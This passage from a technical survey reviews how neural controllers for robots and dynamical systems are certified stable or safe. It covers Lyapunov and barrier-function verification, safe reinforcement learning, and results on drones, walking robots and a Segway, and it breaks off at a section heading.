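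Because the check excludes a ball around the target, it can miss that the system settles somewhere other than the target. For example, the system dx/dt = −x + 0.05 comes to rest at 0.05 instead of the target, 0, but V = x² falls everywhere outside a ball of radius 0.1, so the check passes. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found a similar problem in Chang and colleagues' method. The method does not ensure that the controller produces the input needed to keep the system at the target, so its claim of convergence to the target is unsound. The check can still support the weaker claim that trajectories end up in a small set around the target, if that set is a level set of V.

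The comparison with sums of squares is also questionable. Chang and colleagues report that the pendulum's polynomial certificate passed dReal's check, but many trajectories left its region. A trajectory cannot leave a level set if the function decreases along trajectories everywhere inside it, so the plotted region must differ from what the solver checked.

### Bounding a network over a box

*Bound propagation* uses a network's layered structure, which a satisfiability solver makes little use of. The most widely used program for bound propagation in this field is α,β-CROWN. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the program proves F(x) > 0 for every state x in a box.

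Take F(x) = 1.2 + x − ReLU(2x) for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, where ReLU(y) = max(0, y) is a common type of neuron. If the program used the worst value of each term separately, it would get 1.2 − 1 − 2 = −1.8, which proves nothing. It can instead replace the neuron with a straight line that lies above it. For −2 ≤ y ≤ 2, ReLU(y) ≤ y/2 + 1, so ReLU(2x) ≤ x + 1 and

F(x) ≥ 1.2 + x − (x + 1) = 0.2.

The two x terms cancel, which completes the proof. In a larger network, the program works backwards from the output, replacing each nonlinear operation with linear upper and lower bounds until the overall bound depends only on the state. This takes about as long as computing a gradient.

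The lines can be too loose, especially for products. For F(x) = x·x + 0.1 on the same interval, the best such lower bound is −0.9 if the program treats the two factors as separate quantities. Cutting the interval at 0 raises the bound to 0.1 on each half. This procedure is called *branch and bound*. The program divides any box it cannot settle and tries again, processing tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It also searches for counterexamples. If it runs out of time before it settles every box or finds a counterexample, the result is "unknown".

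The verifier accepts only boxes, whereas a Lyapunov proof concerns a set V < ρ. Yang and colleagues therefore check, at every state in the box, that

either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by at least the required fraction and the next state is still in the box.

States with V ≥ ρ satisfy the condition automatically, so states outside the region the proof is meant to cover can no longer make it fail. This can also enlarge the region. For x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) in two dimensions, V = |x|² falls throughout the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The older method certifies only the circle that fits inside the square (area 3.14), while the new condition certifies the whole square (area 4).

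Li and colleagues' tutorial puts other certificates into the same form. To account for a disturbance w, the verifier treats it as an extra input and checks that the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w), where ψ measures the disturbance's effect. If κ = 0.1 and ψ never exceeds 0.05, a system that starts with V ≤ 0.5 stays in that range, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5. For a control barrier function h, the verifier must show that at each state some permitted input keeps the system safe. Since dh/dt is linear in the input, the verifier needs to try only the extreme inputs, which are −1 and 1 for a motor limited to forces between −1 and 1. This check establishes in advance that a safety filter will always have a solution.

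### What each check allows an engineer to claim

Another exact check uses *mixed-integer programming*, an optimisation method, with an on-off variable for each neuron. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) uses it either to certify the Lyapunov condition or to find counterexamples for retraining. Yang and colleagues point out that this method needs dynamics made of linear pieces. If the real dynamics are curved, the proof applies to an approximation of them.

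For large systems, researchers often use weaker checks. A *gradient search* starts from many states and moves each one in the direction that makes the violation of the certificate's conditions worse. *Statistical testing* simulates trajectories from random starting states and counts how many fail.

| Check | Best result | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solving | No solution | The conditions hold at every state in the region, apart from any excluded ball |
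| Bound propagation with branch and bound | Verified | The conditions hold at every state in the box with V below the chosen level, apart from any excluded set or tolerance |
| Gradient search | No counterexample | This search did not find a violation |
| Statistical testing | All N trajectories reach the target | With 95% confidence, at most about 3/N of starting states drawn in the same way fail in simulation |

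The results of satisfiability solving and bound propagation are only as reliable as the model and the program that encodes the conditions. Yang and colleagues found an error in a 2023 program that Wu and his co-authors had used for an aircraft with six state variables. The program was meant to leave out states where all six variables were within 0.1 of zero, about a millionth of the box of states, but it left out states where any of them was that small, which is 47% of the box. After Wu's group corrected the code, Yang and colleagues could not get it to finish training for that aircraft.

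### Controllers that cannot measure everything

In *state feedback* the controller receives the exact state, while in *output feedback* it receives only some measurements, as in Doyle's example, and has to estimate the rest. Yang and colleagues train a third network, an *observer*, to make this estimate. The proof then has to cover both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. Yang and colleagues believe theirs was the first formal proof for neural controllers and observers of general nonlinear systems.

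They use gradient search during training and run the verifier only afterwards, repeating the check to find the largest level ρ that passes. The runs took between 33 seconds and 8.9 hours.

| System | Variables in the proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, full state | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum, angle measured | 4 | 94 seconds |
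| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours |

The lidar quadrotor measures distances along six rays and has to hold a constant height. Its certified region lies within 10 centimetres of that height and 36 degrees of level. The controller and observer each have two layers of eight neurons, and V is a quadratic function. Simulations suggest that the controller also works from many states outside the certified region. But the proof assumes perfect measurements and an exact model, with uncertainty only about the starting state.

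The pendulum with angle measurements is harder than it may appear because its motor can produce only a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. Earlier work allowed more than eight times that torque.

### Larger regions and harder proofs

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) builds on Yang and colleagues' networks but brings the verifier's bounds into training, so the networks learn functions that are easier to verify. Li and colleagues' two-stage method (2025) works in continuous time and focuses on choosing better training states. The first stage estimates the region of attraction, samples states inside and outside it, and widens the training box to include successful trajectories. The second stage removes counterexamples.

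The certified regions became much larger. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, which has four state variables, the volume was about 330 times that of the best earlier result, or about four times the width if the increase is spread evenly over the four dimensions. For the planar quadrotor, which has six state variables, the reported volume was 150,000 times larger, or about seven times the width in each dimension. That comparison is uneven because the earlier methods formally prove their results for a discrete-time model, whereas the larger region had only been tested with a gradient search that found no violations.

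Verification took 3 to 4 seconds for the two-dimensional systems, while dReal took between 114 seconds and nearly 11 hours. The cart and pole took 21 hours, and dReal returned no answer for it. Li and colleagues could not prove convergence for the quadrotor. They proved only that states with V ≤ 0.2 never leave that set, which took 58 hours even though they checked just a thin band around its edge. Continuous-time systems are harder to verify because dV/dt multiplies the gradient of V by the dynamics, and products are difficult to bound with linear functions.

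The largest system tested is a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, with 12 state variables. After long training, gradient searches still found states that violate the Lyapunov condition, but more than a million simulated trajectories all reached the target. This implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three in a million starting states drawn the same way would fail in simulation. The simulations are good evidence that the controller usually works, but the candidate Lyapunov function V does not certify it, because the condition fails at the states the searches found.

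Satisfiability solvers remain useful for small systems. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), the solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions for a levitated iron ball with three state variables and a controller learned from data. The paper suggests that the true region of attraction is larger than the proven one, because V decreases over a larger set. That may be right, but the decrease doesn't prove it, because a trajectory that starts in the larger set can still leave it.

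### One function for safety, stability and uncertain parameters

When the Lyapunov function and barrier function are separate, sometimes no input satisfies the conditions of both. *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Dawson, Qin and colleagues, 2021) combines them into a single function V. V is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and it is at most c on the safe set and greater than c on the unsafe set. If the controller always makes V decrease, a trajectory that starts in the safe set never enters the unsafe set and converges to the goal.

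Their function also allows for parameters that nobody knows exactly, such as mass or friction. At each state, a single input u must satisfy

dV/dt ≤ −λV for every parameter value θ in the allowed range.

Requiring V to decrease for every θ in a range would mean infinitely many conditions, but if the dynamics are linear in θ, so is dV/dt, and its largest value occurs at a corner of the range. For dx/dt = θx + u with θ between −1 and 1, and V = x², only θ = −1 and θ = 1 need to be checked. The controller u = −2x gives dV/dt = −6x² and −2x² respectively, so it works for every θ between them. It also works if θ changes during the motion, because V does not depend on θ.

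In *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), by contrast, both the controller and V depend on the parameters. This gives the design more freedom, but the proof has to account for how fast the parameters can change, because V changes with them. The first stage of training stops once violations fall below 1% of the generated counterexamples and their number levels off. This provides a good starting point for further training rather than a proof.

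Dawson, Qin and colleagues compared their controllers with *robust model predictive control*, which repeatedly plans ahead for the worst case, on seven simulated problems that included satellite rendezvous and flight near the ground. Their controllers performed as well or better and used at most a tenth as much computation at run time. They did not verify the certificates rigorously, and their plots show small regions where the conditions fail. Citing a theory of *almost Lyapunov functions*, they argue that such regions can cause temporary overshoots without breaking the overall guarantee. But the spike at x = 0.5 shows that small regions are not enough. The argument also requires limits on the size of the regions and the steepness of the dynamics, which random samples do not provide. At run time, the controller may also relax the conditions, with a penalty, so that its optimisation always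 has a solution.

### When no proof appears

A search can fail because no certificate exists. If the region contains a state from which the controller never reaches the target, training V further cannot help. When Yang and colleagues required V to decrease throughout the quadrotor's box, gradient searches always found counterexamples, probably because parts of the box lay outside the region of attraction.

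Uncertain parameters can also rule out a certificate. A controller can stabilise the system dx/dt = x + θu when the value of θ, either 1 or −1, is known. When it is unknown, no single input moves x towards zero in both cases, so no robust certificate of this kind exists.

The conditions can contradict each other. Suppose a robot's state is just its position and safe positions surround an obstacle. Dawson, Qin and colleagues' definition requires V to be greater than c on the obstacle and at most c around it, so a smooth V must have a peak inside the obstacle. The gradient of V is zero at the peak, so no input can make V decrease there, but the definition requires V to decrease everywhere except at the goal. For such a robot, the decrease condition would have to exclude at least part of the obstacle.

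In other cases, a certificate exists but training fails to find it. Li and colleagues' full two-stage method succeeded in every run on the cart and pole, but failed in every run when they replaced its sampling with random sampling or left out the first stage. When they used only the first stage, all the simulated trajectories reached the target, but no run passed the formal check. The certified-training method from 2024 succeeded in only 20% of their runs on the same system.

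Finally, *the verifier may fail to confirm a valid certificate*. This happened with the cart and pole, where dReal returned no answer for a result that α,β-CROWN proved. More time, tighter bounds or a smoother network may help, but retraining on counterexamples cannot, because a valid certificate has none.

The output of the search helps identify which problem has occurred. A trajectory that settles somewhere else shows that the controller is unsuitable for that region. A confirmed counterexample shows only that this V is invalid, since another V might still work. An "unknown" from the verifier could result from any of the three problems.

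## Can a system be kept safe while it is still learning?

A verifier checks a network after training is over. A controller that learns on a real machine has to try actions whose effects it does not yet know, and it goes through many imperfect versions before anyone certifies the last one. A proof about the final controller does not prevent an earlier version from driving the cart into the wall.

Developers often avoid this problem by training in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. It returns when the simulator differs from the machine, or when the controller must keep learning in service. The problem also arose with classical adaptive controllers, but those adjusted a few gains, whereas the learning controllers in this section may change every weight in a network.

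### Learning by trial and error

In *reinforcement learning*, the learner observes the state x at each step, chooses an action a and receives a cost c(x, a). (Many papers use rewards, which are negative costs.) Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, so the policy is the controller. The policy's value function is the expected total cost from a given state onward. The learner estimates this function from experience, makes lower-cost actions more likely, and repeats. To find out which actions have lower costs, it has to *explore*, or take actions other than those that currently look best.

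Exploration cannot be safe without some prior knowledge. If a learner does not know which way its input pushes an unstable machine, any input it applies near a limit may take the state past that limit. A learner that starts far from the limit has room to test a small input. Suppose the machine obeys x(t+1) = 2x(t) + bu(t), where b is 1 or −1, and must stay within |x| ≤ 1. At x = 0.1, the learner can apply an input of 0.1 and learn b from whether the state moves to 0.3 or stays at 0.1.

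### Exploring inside a region of attraction

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, turn this idea into an algorithm. The designer supplies a rough model of the machine, a Lyapunov function V and an initial policy that works in some small region around the target. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an error bar for every state and input, estimates what the rough model gets wrong. Its error bars are narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

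1. Adjust the policy to lower the predicted cost, with a penalty where V might not fall.
2. At each point of a grid, compute the highest value that V could take at the next step, given the error bars. Find the largest set V ≤ c in which V falls at every grid point, by a margin that covers the states in between.
3. Among the pairs of state and input that keep the next state inside this set, choose the one with the widest error bar.
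4. Drive the machine to that state with the current policy, apply the input and add the result to the data.

With V = |x| as the Lyapunov function, V is certain to fall if the policy moves the state from 0.5 to 0.3 ± 0.1. If the policy moves the state from 1 to 0.7 ± 0.4, the next state could be 1.1, so the algorithm cannot certify x = 1. Measurements at nearby states may reduce the uncertainty to ±0.2, which would let the algorithm certify it. The learner may also try inputs that raise V, provided the next state stays within the certified limit. If that limit is 0.8, it may try an input that moves the state from 0.5 to 0.6 ± 0.15, because the policy can bring the state back from there.

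The main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole learning process, every certified set lies inside the true region of attraction and no experiment leaves that region. After a finite number of measurements, the algorithm has also explored at least as much as an algorithm that was given nearly exact next values of V throughout the safe set from the start.

The theorem assumes that the machine has no random disturbances and that the learner can measure its state, with only bounded or similarly well-behaved noise. The model's error must also be smooth in a particular sense, with a known bound on its size. Data alone cannot confirm that bound, because the error could always spike between measurements. The exploration result also assumes that the learner can reach any state in the certified set, which is often false for a real machine.

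Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque. The rough model had too little mass and no friction. The policy was a neural network with two layers of 32 neurons. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and the pendulum had never fallen.

The theorem does not quite cover this experiment. The error bars it requires were too wide for efficient learning, so Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed them at twice the model's standard deviation. The bound then holds with high probability at any one state, but not at every state at once. If each bound held with 95% probability, an average of 50 in every 1,000 would be wrong. The pendulum result is therefore evidence that the method works in one simulation, with a weaker guarantee than the theorem's.

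### A Lyapunov function that changes shape

The certified set can be much smaller than the true region of attraction if V has the wrong shape. A quadratic V has elliptical level sets, and few regions of attraction are ellipses. The earlier *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) has the same restriction, because it explores the region of attraction of a fixed controller with a given V.

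Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) train the Lyapunov function V itself in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*. They set V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), where φ is a network in which each layer outputs zero if and only if its input is zero. To ensure this, they never let a layer have fewer outputs than inputs, and they build each weight matrix around a block GᵀG + εI, which is always invertible. V is then zero at the target and positive elsewhere, whatever values training gives G.

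Training starts from a certified set, where the Lyapunov function V is at most c, and samples states from a slightly larger set. A simulation runs each state forward for a fixed number of steps. If the trajectory ends in the certified set, the original state must be safe, because V falls from then on. The program labels such states "safe", reshapes V so that its level set includes them, and checks the new set on a grid. The set is not guaranteed to grow in every round. For a simulated pendulum, it eventually covered most of the true safe region, and more of it than a quadratic function or a sum-of-squares polynomial did.

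The controller in this test was fixed and linear, and the program could simulate the true dynamics from states it had not yet certified. On a real machine, trial runs from those states would carry the risk that safe exploration is meant to avoid. Richards and colleagues propose combining their Lyapunov function V with a statistical model to explore safely.

### Keeping the average within a budget

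A *constrained Markov decision process* describes a different kind of safety. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, the ordinary cost c, a second cost d(x) for undesirable states, and a budget d₀. The learner must

minimise E[Σ c(x, a)] subject to E[Σ d(x)] ≤ d₀,

where the sums run over a whole attempt, from the starting state to the end.

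The usual method adds a multiple of d to the ordinary cost and adjusts the multiplier during training. The policy it converges to should meet the budget, but the policies along the way may not. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start instead from a policy that already meets it. They construct a function L that is non-negative, zero at the end of an attempt and at most d₀ at the start, and they allow only policies that satisfy

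L(x) ≥ d(x) + E[L(next state)] at every state.

This is the supermartingale condition with a running cost added. Applying it at each state in turn, from start to end, shows that the expected total of d is at most L(x₀), and so at most d₀. The limit on the expected total over a whole attempt can therefore be enforced through a separate condition at each state. Each condition is linear in the action probabilities, so a standard optimiser can handle it.

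The expected future d-cost of the starting policy would serve as L, but it would leave almost no room for improvement. Chow and colleagues therefore divide the unused budget evenly among the steps. If the policy passes through 2 obstacles on average, takes 50 steps and has a budget of 5, each step gets an allowance of (5 − 2)/50 = 0.06. The learner improves the policy within these allowances, recomputes L for the new policy and repeats. If the model is known and the calculations are exact, every new policy stays within the budget and has an expected cost no higher than the previous one's. The sequence is not guaranteed to reach the best policy unless the starting policy was already close to it.

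The experiment simulated a vehicle on a 25 × 25 grid, where 5% of moves did not go as intended. With a known model, policy iteration under the Lyapunov condition stayed within the budget at every density of obstacles and performed well. Several older, conservative methods also stayed within the budget but hardly improved on the starting policy. The multiplier method began to exceed the budget as the obstacles became denser.

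Chow and colleagues then replaced the exact calculations with neural networks, which were not given the model. Once these learners had found a safe policy, all their later policies stayed within the budget. But they began from a random policy, so the proof's starting assumption did not hold. The proof also applies to the networks only if their errors are small. The method needed a finite list of actions, but a follow-up, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), extends it to continuous actions, such as motor forces.

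A limit on the average number of collisions still allows many collisions in a single attempt. For example, a vehicle that avoids every obstacle in 95% of attempts and passes through 100 obstacles in each of the others meets a limit of 5. A designer can set a stricter limit by ending each attempt at the first crash, because the average number of crashes per attempt is then the probability of a crash. Even if every policy used in training meets a limit of 0.01, 10,000 training attempts may still produce 100 crashes on average. Berkenkamp's theorem, by contrast, gives a high probability that no failure happens during the entire training.

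### A filter around the learner

A safety filter also acts on every trajectory, and it works with any learning algorithm. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) places one between the learner and the machine. The designer supplies a barrier function and a rough model, and a Gaussian process estimates the dynamics that the model misses. The filter makes the smallest correction to the learner's action that satisfies the barrier condition for every model within the error bars.

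For the point that must keep x ≤ 1, with γ = 2 and an unknown wind, the upper limit on the velocity input is 2(1 − x) minus the strongest wind consistent with the data. At x = 0.9, if the wind could be as strong as 0.5, the limit is −0.3 and the point must move away from the edge. Once measurements have narrowed the wind to between 0.08 and 0.12, the limit rises to 0.08, so a better model lets the learner use a wider range of velocities.

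A filter can also interfere with learning. If the learner proposes 1 and the filter applies 0.08, the resulting cost gives no information about an input of 1, and a learner that ignores the correction may keep proposing 1 indefinitely. Cheng and colleagues add the accumulated corrections to the next policy, so exploration starts near actions the filter would accept. *Guided by Guardrails* (2025) also uses barrier functions to teach a learning robot.

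The filter is guaranteed to keep the state in the safe set throughout training with high probability, provided that the barrier function is valid, the error bars are reliable and the filter's optimisation problem has a solution at every state. This does not guarantee that the learner will ever perform well. In simulations of a pendulum and of cars following one another, the filtered learners stayed safe and needed less experience than the unfiltered ones. The designer had to find the barrier function, which may be the hardest part for a complicated machine.

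### Learning the model or the barrier

Researchers developed these methods between 2017 and 2019 and demonstrated them on a pendulum, a grid and a simulated line of cars. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) cites later applications to data-centre cooling and uncrewed boats. Much recent research concerns what a designer has to supply before learning starts.

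A barrier function of the state alone defines which states are acceptable, but the filter still needs a model to work out which actions lead to them. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) concerns barrier functions of both the state and the action. For the point without wind, such a function is B(x, u) = 2(1 − x) − u, and the filter accepts any u with B ≥ 0. If a program can learn B from recorded movements, the filter no longer needs a model. But an error in B then does the same damage as an error in the model, so someone has to bound it.

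Designers can build physical knowledge into a model. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that converts measurements into coordinates in which the motion is linear. Keeping the singular values of the linear map below 1 ensures that its predictions decay. This restriction is useful for a machine known to be stable, but the model would predict stability even for an unstable one, so the restriction cannot replace error bars. The tutorial also covers Gaussian processes whose predictions obey conservation of energy.

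These methods are still hard to apply to large systems. Berkenkamp's grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Chow's exact method solves an optimisation problem for every state. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is an attempt to provide safety proofs for larger systems.

### When is a value function a proof?

Most reinforcement learners already estimate a value function, which can sometimes serve as the certificate. Suppose the total cost V(x) is finite and the cost at each step is positive everywhere except at the target. Since V(x) equals the present cost plus V at the next state, V falls at every step until the system reaches the target. Berkenkamp and colleagues give this reason for using a value function as the certificate in their pendulum experiment.

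Most learners, however, *discount* the future, which means that they multiply a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1. For x(t+1) = 1.05x(t), with cost x² and γ = 0.9, this gives

V(x) = x²/(1 − 0.9 × 1.05²) ≈ 129x².

V is finite, zero at the target and positive elsewhere, yet both the state and V grow forever. The pendulum learner also discounted its costs, so its certificate depended on the grid check.

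*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* shows when discounted values do give a proof for a random system. Suppose the system must return to a target again and again. The learner receives a reward of 1 for each step in the target and 0 elsewhere, so its expected discounted reward V is at most C = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Let W = C − V. If the policy reaches the target with probability one, in an expected time of at most H steps from any state, then W decreases on average by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) at each step outside the target, which makes it a valid certificate.

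A second theorem covers rules of the form "if the system keeps returning to A, it must also keep returning to B". Combinations of such rules can express anything in linear temporal logic, a standard language for stating what must happen always, eventually or repeatedly. For a single rule of this form, the learner receives a reward in B and a smaller penalty in A outside B, and it discounts future rewards only at those steps.

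The experiments used a 20 × 20 maze with slippery floors and eight requirements. For each requirement, the researchers took one policy that satisfies it with probability one and another that does not, and computed the values exactly from the known model. All the certificates for the satisfying policies passed the check, and all the others failed. An independent program, PRISM, confirmed that the failing policies met their requirements with probabilities of 2% to 83%. This confirms the theorems on finite examples, but the experiments did not test values estimated by a learner, and PRISM could already verify policies in models of this size.

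When values are learned, approximation error can invalidate the proof. Suppose a robot moves one step closer to its target each time and stays there once it arrives. At k steps from the target, W falls by γ^(k−1). With γ = 0.99, that is 0.91 at ten steps but only 0.00004 at a thousand steps, while V can be as large as 100. If the estimate of V may be wrong by up to e at each state, the estimated change may be wrong by up to 2e. To be sure that W falls at a thousand steps, the learner would have to estimate V to within about 0.00002, or one part in 4.6 million of its range. Raising γ to 0.9999 relaxes this to about one part in 22,000, but a learner usually needs more experience with such a long horizon.

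A program can still check an estimated W directly, and if the conditions hold at every state, the proof is valid however W was obtained. A failed check is harder to interpret. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* attributes it to errors in the estimate, but this follows only if the policy meets the requirement within a bounded expected time, which is what the user wanted to find out. The paper leaves open how estimation error affects the method and how to correct it. Its theorems also cover only policies that succeed with probability one, which excludes the requirement to stay within a fixed limit forever under Gaussian noise.

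Such a certificate applies to one fixed policy. A learner that estimates the policy's value from its own experience must run that policy on the machine before anyone knows whether it is safe. It could use a model to estimate the value instead, but the proof would need a bound on the model's error, as Berkenkamp's proof does.

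## What have these methods guaranteed on real robots?

When a small drone lands, the air its propellers push down builds up beneath it and lifts it. No simple formula describes this *ground effect* well for four propellers, so a drone whose controller relies on a standard model tends to stop short of the floor. A neural network can learn the missing force from flight data, but the stability proof must then allow for the network's errors.

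### Landing with a learned model of the air

Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, trained a network to predict the extra force f̂ and subtracted the prediction from the force the drone's propellers should produce. The difficulty is that f̂ depends on the motor command u, because faster propellers move more air. In one dimension, if the total force should be c, the controller has to solve u = c − f̂(u). Neural-Lander puts the previous command on the right-hand side:

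u_k = c − f̂(u_{k−1}).

If c = 10 and f̂(u) = 0.5u, commands that start at 10 go to 5, 7.5 and 6.25 and settle at 6.67. If f̂(u) = 1.5u instead, the solution is 4, but commands that start at 5 go to 2.5, 6.25 and 0.6, and the swings keep growing. Convergence therefore depends on the network's *Lipschitz constant* L, the most its output can change per unit change in its input.

Each layer's weights in a ReLU network can stretch a vector by at most some factor, and L is at most the product of these factors. If each of five layers can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 3, L is at most 243. *Spectral normalisation* rescales the weights during training so that the product stays below a chosen limit.

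The proof uses V = ½m|s|², where m is the drone's mass and s combines its errors in position and velocity. It shows that

dV/dt ≤ −(k − Lρ)|s|² + ε|s|,

where k is the feedback gain, ε is the network's largest error, and ρ limits how much the command changes between steps, relative to |s|. The term Lρ is the price of using the old command. If k exceeds Lρ, V falls whenever |s| is above ε/(k − Lρ), so the error shrinks exponentially to a ball of that size. Without a limit on L, this step fails.

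The assumption about ρ is too strong as written. Under it, the command cannot change when s is zero, yet a drone on a curved path must keep changing its command. The paper's supporting argument instead limits the change to a small constant δ, and the same calculation then yields a ball of size (ε + Lδ)/k. The bound ε on the worst error is harder to justify. Shi and colleagues support it with the general observation that networks do well on data similar to their training data.

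A pilot flew a 1.47 kg drone for almost six minutes to collect data. Seventeen cameras in the room measured its position. The baseline was the same controller with f̂ set to zero. On landing, the baseline's height was off by 13 cm, while Neural-Lander brought the drone to the floor. On an elliptical path partly over a table, a network also trained on flights near the table cut the height error from 15.3 cm to 2.7 cm.

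That baseline could not remove a constant offset. A controller with an integral term can, but Shi and colleagues found that its performance was sensitive to tuning. Their comparison shows that the learned force helps, though perhaps by less than this when compared with a well-tuned alternative. Networks without spectral normalisation could produce unexpected commands that crashed the drone, which supports the key step of the proof. But the paper gives no value for ε, so the theorem gives no figure in centimetres to compare with the flight results.

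### Adapting to wind

A network trained in still air cannot predict wind forces. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) approximate the unknown force as φ(x)a, where the network φ is the same in every wind and a is a list of 12 coefficients for the current wind. They trained φ on 12 minutes of flight in six steady winds of up to 22 km/h. They also trained a second network to identify the wind from φ's output, and penalised φ when it succeeded, so that information about the wind would be carried by a instead. In flight, φ stays fixed and the controller updates only â, its estimate of a.

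In one dimension, with unit mass and a fixed adaptation gain P, the update is

dâ/dt = −λâ − (Pφ/R)(φâ − y) + Pφs.

The first term is leakage. The second corrects errors in predicting the measured force y, with R set according to how noisy y is, and the third responds to the tracking error s. Let ã = â − a, and let d be the part of the force that no choice of coefficients can reproduce. The tracking error obeys ds/dt = −Ks − φã + d, where K is a fixed feedback gain. With V = s²/2 + ã²/(2P), the terms in φãs cancel, as in the Lyapunov designs of the 1960s, and

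dV/dt = −Ks² − (λ/P + φ²/R)ã² + terms that contain d, the measurement noise, a or da/dt.

The coefficient of ã² stays negative even when φ is zero, so the proof does not need persistent excitation. The full controller also updates P during flight. By its theorem, the position error converges exponentially to a ball whose size depends on d, the measurement noise, how fast the wind changes, and λ|a|, the term that leakage adds. Leakage caused bursts in the earlier scalar example because that plant needed its learned gain to stay stable. Here the fixed feedback already stabilises the drone, and adaptation only has to cancel the aerodynamic force.

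The drone flew six laps of a 2.5-metre-wide figure of eight in a wind tunnel. One of the baselines, *incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion* (INDI), estimates the unknown force from measured acceleration. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres.

| Wind, km/h | Fixed nonlinear controller | L1 adaptive control | INDI | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
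| 15.1 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| 30.6 | 14.7 | 11.1 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| 43.6 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 10.1 | 8.7 |
| Varying from 22 to 39 | 28.2 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly was the most accurate in every wind, including those stronger than any in its training data, though its lead over INDI shrank to 14% at 43.6 km/h. In that wind, a version whose network was trained on data from a different drone was nearly as accurate, with a mean error of 9.4 cm. All these measurements come from one path in one wind tunnel. Under its assumptions, the theorem guarantees that the error ball is finite, but calculating its size requires values for d and several constants.

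### Walking robots

A walking robot's velocity jumps each time a foot hits the ground, and V may jump with it. In 2014, Aaron Ames, Kevin Galloway, Koushil Sreenath and Jessy Grizzle made V fall fast enough during each step to outweigh the jump. For example, if a landing can multiply V by 4 and a step lasts half a second, V must decay at a rate above ln 4/0.5, or about 2.8 per second. They proved that a repeating gait is exponentially stable in a model with instantaneous impacts, provided the gait is already stable once the controlled joints follow their pattern exactly. They used the method to make MABEL, a two-legged robot, walk. A boom kept MABEL from falling sideways, so the experiment tested only forward balance.

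Ruben Grandia and colleagues used barrier functions in 2021 to keep the feet of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on stepping stones. They put the barrier condition into both a slow planner and a fast controller, so that the planner would not choose a movement the controller had to interrupt. The method worked in simulation and on the robot. The barrier constrains where the feet land, so it protects the robot only if the stones are where the map shows them and the feet do not slip.

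### Following a path with a learned metric

Dawson and colleagues note that a contraction metric limits a robot's distance from its desired path to at most R·e^(−λt) times the starting distance. Here λ is the convergence rate, and R is the square root of the ratio between the metric's largest and smallest eigenvalues. If that ratio is 100, R is 10, and the bound allows a robot that starts 10 cm from its path to move up to a metre away before it converges. A learned metric with a fast convergence rate can therefore still give a bound too loose to guarantee safety in a narrow corridor.

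Dawei Sun, Susmit Jha and Chuchu Fan trained a controller and a contraction metric together in 2020 and tested them in simulation. Sumeet Singh and colleagues tested a related idea on hardware. They required a learned model of a quadrotor to admit a contraction metric, so that some controller could track any path planned with the model. On a quadrotor restricted to motion in a plane, this improved tracking over models from ordinary regression, especially with little training data. The flights support the method, but the proof is incomplete because they imposed the contraction condition only at sampled states.

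### When the camera is wrong

A safety filter acts on an estimate of the state, and a learned vision system may get that estimate wrong. In 2020, Sarah Dean, Andrew Taylor and colleagues introduced *measurement-robust* barrier functions for estimates with a known error bound. In the earlier example, a point must keep x ≤ 1, with γ = 2. If the camera gives a position of 0.9 that may be wrong by up to 0.05, the true position could be 0.95. The filter must therefore limit the velocity to 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, half of what it would allow if the measurement were exact.

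In general the margin also has to grow with the size of the input, because an error in the state makes the input's effect uncertain. Suppose each unit of input raises dh/dt by 1 but adds 1.2 to the required margin. A larger input then makes the condition harder to satisfy, and the filter may have no solution.

Ryan Cosner and colleagues tested the approach in 2021 on a two-wheeled balancing robot (a Segway) that estimated its state with a stereo camera. The theorem requires a bound on the camera's error at every state the robot may visit. Test images can support such a bound for a familiar room but cannot establish it for a room with different lighting.

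### A thousand agents

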